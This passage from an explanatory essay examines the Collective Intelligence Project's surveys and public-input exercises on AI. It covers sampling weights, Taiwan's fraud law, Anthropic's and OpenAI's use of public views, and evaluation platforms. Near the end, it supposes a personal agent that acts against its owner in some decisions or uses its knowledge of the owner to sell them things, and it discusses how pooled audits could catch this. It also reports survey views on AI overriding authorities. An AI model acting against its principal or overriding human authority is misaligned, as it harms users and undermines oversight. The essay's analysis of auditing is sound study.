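Here pᵢ is the share of the sample in group i, and qᵢ is that group's share of the world's population. A perfect match scores 1. The samples score 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. When Hadfield sorts people by country, gender and age together, the average falls to 0.34, which means about two thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups to match the world's population. With 2,699 such groups, even the best possible sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79.

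An analyst can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few individuals then determine much of the result. Hadfield calculates that, after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round is as precise as a random sample of 189 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Weighting by country and by town or countryside reduces the equivalent sample to 96 people and raises the margin to 10 points, because so few participants are rural. The gap between 58% and 28% is too large for either margin to explain, but the slight rise each round in support for AI's decisions, which CIP noted in its snapshot, could be sampling error.

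Weighting can't make up for the absence of people who had no chance to take part. Giving extra weight to a villager who does paid surveys online, for example, won't show what neighbours without a connection think. CIP acknowledges in *Built on Shared Knowledge* that participants need reliable internet access and are mostly urban, and that 67% are under 35. *Towards the study of world misinformation* makes the same complaint about research on Prolific and similar platforms, and includes people in conflict zones and refugee camps among those researchers miss. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the people missing from an online panel probably use AI less. In round 8, 98% of participants encountered AI at least weekly.

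CIP nevertheless describes its participants in the index as "a representative sample of the globe", though it warned readers that round 8 was not a nationally representative poll. The World Values Survey, an older project, interviews about 58,000 people per wave. It scores only 0.20 on Hadfield's measure because it covers fewer countries, but after weighting it is as precise as a random sample of 5,695 people.

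### Other surveys

The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked about chatbots for the first time in its annual survey of trust in professions, which covers 31 countries. On average, 23% of respondents found chatbots trustworthy and 40% found them untrustworthy, while 13% found politicians trustworthy. Both surveys found more trust in chatbots than in politicians, but Ipsos found less than half the level of trust in chatbots that CIP did. The gap could be due to CIP's question, which asked whether chatbots act in the participant's own interests, or to its sample, which uses AI a great deal.

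Ipsos's results give less support to CIP's finding that people trust chatbots but distrust the companies that make them. Ipsos found that 31% of people consider tech entrepreneurs trustworthy, a higher share than for chatbots. Entrepreneurs are not quite the same as AI companies, and in the United States only 22% trusted them. Still, CIP's finding may not hold when people are asked different questions.

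The surveys agree more on geography. The nine countries where Ipsos found that a majority distrusted chatbots were all European or English-speaking. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries but that worry is high in the West. In CIP's eighth round, people in sub-Saharan Africa were the most hopeful, and 80% expected AI's benefits to reach their region.

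Researchers can reach people whom an online panel misses. For UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the polling agency GeoPoll interviewed people mainly by telephone, about 1,000 per country, which is enough for national estimates. A larger sample alone would not correct for the people a survey misses. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in December 2025, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But Anthropic's participants had to be willing to talk to an AI company, and the margin of error doesn't account for any bias this introduces.

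### Preferring AI to representatives

Siddarth wants the public to have more control over AI, but these results raise the possibility that some people might choose to give that control away. In round 8, CIP asked whether AI would do better than elected governments at deciding how the technology affects people's lives, and 38% agreed while 28% disagreed. For an AI wealth fund that had reached global scale, 69% wanted a large representative council to run it, but more participants would choose its members mainly for expertise (48%) than by election (34%). If companies and governments acted on such answers, public input could add to the concentration of power that Siddarth wants democracy to constrain.

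But people can think AI could make better decisions without wanting it to govern. In round 6, about eight in ten participants preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Only 28% of participants in the 2025 dialogues thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. CIP suspects that people are responding to the reliability they find in chatbots but not in institutions. That seems right, but the comparison is unfair to representatives, who have to disappoint some constituents to settle disputes among them, while a chatbot serves one person at a time.

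## What companies and governments did with public input

### OpenAI and overreliance

In June 2023 CIP asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some of the participants, then consider and respond to the results. Andresen (2023) expected more, writing in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* on OpenAI's forum that the exercise would inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them.

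For the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time and picked one, and a website called AllOurIdeas ranked all 136 statements by their wins and losses. CIP wrote 92 of the statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One said that satellite navigation had stopped people memorising their surroundings, and that she saw herself "falling into that same trap" with ChatGPT.

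The second-ranked statement called for sufficient regulation, and the last-ranked one called for getting rid of it. CIP's first finding was therefore that people want regulation, but none of the six recommendations it gave OpenAI was for a law. Most were voluntary steps for companies, such as monitoring models after release, testing for overreliance and sharing data on how people use chatbots. This was partly because CIP had designed the exercise around tests that a developer could run. It also removed statements that it could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL".

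In its response, which CIP printed in the report, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to work it had already published and promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but gave no date and named no test that a model would have to pass. CIP has not named any model or release that OpenAI changed as a result.

### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

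Taiwan offered a better chance of a binding result because the partner was a government. In *Alignment Assemblies*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that its partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began in May 2023 and that it hoped to give policymakers "critical information". CIP went further in its own document, also titled *Alignment Assemblies*, and promised that the first results would enter policy within a year.

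The best-documented event took place on 23 March 2024 and concerned false information on large online platforms. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that organisers sent 200,000 random text messages, received 1,760 usable replies and brought together 447 people in 44 online groups. Unlike the Americans who wrote rules for Anthropic, participants received reading material and discussed policy options together. Fewer than 1% of the people contacted replied, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The ministry ran the event with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's centre for deliberative democracy, so CIP's part seems to have been indirect.

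Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister at the time and has since represented CIP at events, says more than 85% of participants were happy with a package of proposals and the rest could live with it. Tang says the package became law within two months as a result, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

After the discussion, 85.5% of participants favoured substantial fines for platforms that harm the integrity of information through misuse of AI, according to the ministry's figures, which appear in a Japanese commentary, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*. Support had been 4.4 percentage points higher before the discussion. The ministry claimed only that the assembly's results would "correspond to" a fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed.

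The timing also weakens Tang's claim. Yu (2024) reports in *Taiwan Counters FIMI* that parliament had already introduced identity checks for online advertisers and liability for platforms in May 2023, ten months before the assembly met. Parliament passed the new fraud act in July 2024, together with changes to the laws on surveillance, criminal procedure and money laundering, any of which might have reduced scams. The assembly may have strengthened support for the act or influenced details such as the labelling of deepfakes in advertisements, but it did not set the direction of the legislation.

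The act constrains powerful companies. It came into force on 31 July 2024, according to *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024), published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Platforms must keep fraudulent advertisements off their services, and a foreign platform covered by the act can be fined for not appointing a legal representative in Taiwan, according to the law firm Winkler Partners in *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The act is binding because an elected parliament passed it, and that parliament could have ignored the assembly.

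A second result was a request for voluntary testing. On 17 April 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the assembly's concerns and ask them to submit language models to its new evaluation centre. In *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, the ministry reports that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement. Agreeing to the tests does not oblige the companies to fix any problems found.

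### Creative Commons

At its summit in October 2023, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, ran an assembly on how it should respond when developers train AI on work under those licences. Its general counsel was among the organisers, so they had some ability to act on the answers. But they asked a community of open-culture enthusiasts, and according to Open Future's *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, 30 activists and experts had drawn up a set of principles before the assembly began. The organisers then continued the discussion online for six weeks in early 2024.

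CIP lists six principles as the result of the assembly. In *Six Insights on Preference Signals for AI Training*, Creative Commons considers a possible next step, signals that would tell AI developers how creators want their work used. The idea plausibly came from the assembly, though Creative Commons was also consulting people in other ways. The signals would work only if developers chose, or were legally required, to respect them.

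### One principle in Claude

The clearest change to a company's product was small. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, based on its 2023 public input experiment with CIP.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) made its influence on Claude sound much greater than Anthropic did. CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), published the same month, says the new Claude "was based on the constitution we created", but Anthropic reported taking one of that constitution's 75 principles.

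By January 2026 Anthropic had replaced its list of principles with a 79-page document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Abiri praises the document's seriousness but objects to how Anthropic made it. Abiri argues that Anthropic had shown by experiment that the public could help write a constitution and that this changed the result, but then published one that "makes no reference to the experiment" and uses none of its lessons. Publishing the document makes Anthropic's intentions transparent, but Abiri thinks this does not make them legitimate, because the people Claude affects never authorised them.

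The credits in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) support the complaint about who took part. They list Anthropic staff, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and acknowledge colleagues and external reviewers, but do not mention CIP or a public process. The claim that none of the lessons survived is harder to establish, because Anthropic could have absorbed the public's emphasis on impartiality without citing it. Abiri also overlooks the disability principle in Claude 3 when stating that Anthropic's product arm "ignored the evidence".

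Abiri also expects a lot from the experiment. Anthropic used small models to save time and computing power, and participants voted on one-line rules. Nobody has shown that the method can produce a long document whose reasons have to fit together. The 2023 process would not meet Abiri's own standard of legitimacy either, because a thousand Americans cannot authorise rules for users in dozens of other countries. Abiri proposes that public institutions hold the authority, perhaps with citizens drafting the text, which would require far more than repeating the experiment.

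The strongest part of Abiri's case concerns which models the constitution covers more than who wrote it. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic relied on its contract in refusing to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Even so, Abiri cites reports that US forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran that March. Even if Anthropic had adopted all 75 of the public's principles, they would not necessarily have applied to military models.

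### Public comments on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has since built a more regular process. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort to turn public views into amendments to the Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The participants' rankings and the model's agreed about 80% of the time.

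OpenAI concludes that people largely agree with the Spec, but they were agreeing with one model's interpretation of it. The company acknowledges that this model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of what the Spec required. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

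Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others.

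One reason for this caution is mass persuasion, which OpenAI cites as a risk that its study could not capture. Someone who judges a single political message cannot see what would happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them. But OpenAI also decides when such a risk outweighs what people asked for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control", which is too strong because the company has the final say.

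### Advice and authority

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed for AI governance, can be used to compare these cases by how far an authority, such as a company, has handed a decision to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. Higher up, it takes advice from the public, and higher still, it must follow the outcome of the process. At the top, the process can also raise its own questions and change its own rules.

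By this measure, OpenAI's two exercises, Anthropic's experiment, Taiwan's assembly and the Creative Commons assembly were all advisory. Some advice received only a polite reply and some led to a new principle in a commercial model, but in every case the organisation receiving it could have declined. Taiwan's fraud act binds platforms because parliament passed it, which fits Himmelreich's view that existing institutions should do this work. OpenAI could move up a level without giving up every decision, for example by promising in advance to adopt any amendment that a large majority in every region supports, unless an outside panel finds it dangerous.

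### Testing as leverage

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) claims wider influence than these cases show. In its review of 2025, it says that Meta, Cohere, and the British and American AI safety institutes were among those that used its Global Dialogues. It also says that results from Weval, its testing platform, influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but it names no model or release that changed. The claims may well be true, since companies rarely discuss such decisions, but outsiders cannot check them as they can check the Claude 3 principle.

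CIP built Weval to turn values into what it calls "leverage." People who can't code, such as doctors or election monitors, can write questions and describe what a good answer should contain, and the platform compares how models perform. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and local groups found that most models gave generic answers to practical questions about voting, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

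For a project on political bias, CIP asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what an unbiased chatbot would do. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with what CIP calls over 70% consensus across political groups. This wording leaves it unclear whether over 70% of people accepted each criterion or all the groups accepted over 70% of the criteria. The shared principles were truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which conflict whenever the evidence favours one party's position.

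Samiksha, which CIP launched in India with Microsoft Research and the data company Karya, can reveal failures that developers would miss with an English-language test. Karya's workers were paid to write and judge questions about health, farming, education and law. The project has more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. That is about four evaluations per query, split among all the models tested, so the results should be more reliable for a whole language or subject than for any single question.

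Nobody is required to act on a poor score on either test. A poor score might embarrass a developer or lead customers to switch, but the company can also dispute the test or train its next model on the published questions. A developer would have to act if a government refused to buy any model below a stated score, or if the law required a pass before release. Someone other than the developer would need to set the pass mark and have the power to enforce it. CIP wants Samiksha to inform purchases and authorisations by Indian authorities, who could enforce a pass mark. But if the scores only inform a purchase, they are still just advice, and an official could buy a low-scoring model because it was cheap.

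CIP's independence would matter more if its scores had consequences. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder, and it is working with Anthropic and Karya on tests of legal and agricultural AI in India. Cooperating with AI companies gives evaluators access and expertise, but also a reason not to fail a partner's model.

### Siddarth on what public input cannot do

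Siddarth has described these limits more openly than CIP has in some of its publicity. In a 2025 talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, she said public input works well when societies want different things, as they do with relationships between people and AI. She said it also helps to define contested ideas such as political bias, and to protect rights people already have, such as free elections in Taiwan. But she called it "not that helpful for constraints on power" because participants seldom have leverage, and said of CIP's projects, "All of these things we did voluntarily."

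This was a sharper version of the view in CIP's 2024 roadmap, where CIP called public input "necessary but not sufficient" and looked forward to institutions that could "actually compel action based on the public interest" by 2030. In the talk, Siddarth described two ways AI might take power from people. It could damage elections and markets, or important decisions could move elsewhere while elections and markets carried on as before. She concentrates on the first because she thinks it would lead to the second anyway. The dispute over Claude's military use suggests that the second can also arise by itself, since a company and a government department were settling a question about war through a contract.

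Her main proposal is the personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person and helps them "choose, negotiate and exit". Suppose an insurer's software rejects a claim. The customer's agent could find the relevant rule, contest the decision and, if that failed, move the policy to a competitor. Siddarth argues that people subject to automated decisions should be able to take an active part in them. Unlike a survey response, a credible threat to leave costs a company money. But the threat only works where people have an alternative, which they don't with a tax authority or a monopoly.

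An agent also has to represent its owner accurately. CIP's Digital Twin Evaluation Framework uses Global Dialogues data to test whether models reproduce the views of different demographic groups. This can expose a model that attributes a Californian's opinions to everyone. It is less useful for testing how well a model represents an individual, because a model might correctly predict that 60% of a group opposes something and still be wrong about its own user. Even an agent that predicted its user's views perfectly could use that ability to sell them things. CIP therefore wants agents to follow fiduciary rules, which would require them to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must do for a client. Lawyers observe that duty partly because courts and professional bodies can punish them. If the leading AI companies supply the agents, the public would need similar protection against the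 same companies it hopes to constrain.

Siddarth's second requirement is that people can audit their agents with little effort. This is difficult for one person. If an agent acts against its owner in 1% of its decisions and the owner checks 20 at random, the chance of finding even one bad decision is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a thousand users of the same agent each checked one decision and pooled the results, the chance would be above 99.9%, provided they could recognise a bad decision. Low-effort auditing is therefore most promising when users share the work and an independent body collects their reports and has the right to inspect the agent's records.

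The third requirement is coordination. Siddarth expects interactions to grow "exponentially compared to the number of agents". The number of possible coalitions does grow exponentially, but the number of pairs grows only quadratically, from 45 among 10 agents to 499,500 among 1,000. She treats this as a problem for collective intelligence and does not offer a design. CIP had urged great caution about personal agents in its roadmap, since "any form of delegation could lead to loss of agency".

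Coordinating their agents could also give people the leverage that public input lacks. An agent bargaining alone has little effect on a large company, but a million agents that could all leave together could demand terms, as a trade union does. Their owners would first have to agree on what to demand, and someone would have to stop whoever ran the coordinating software from becoming another concentrated power.
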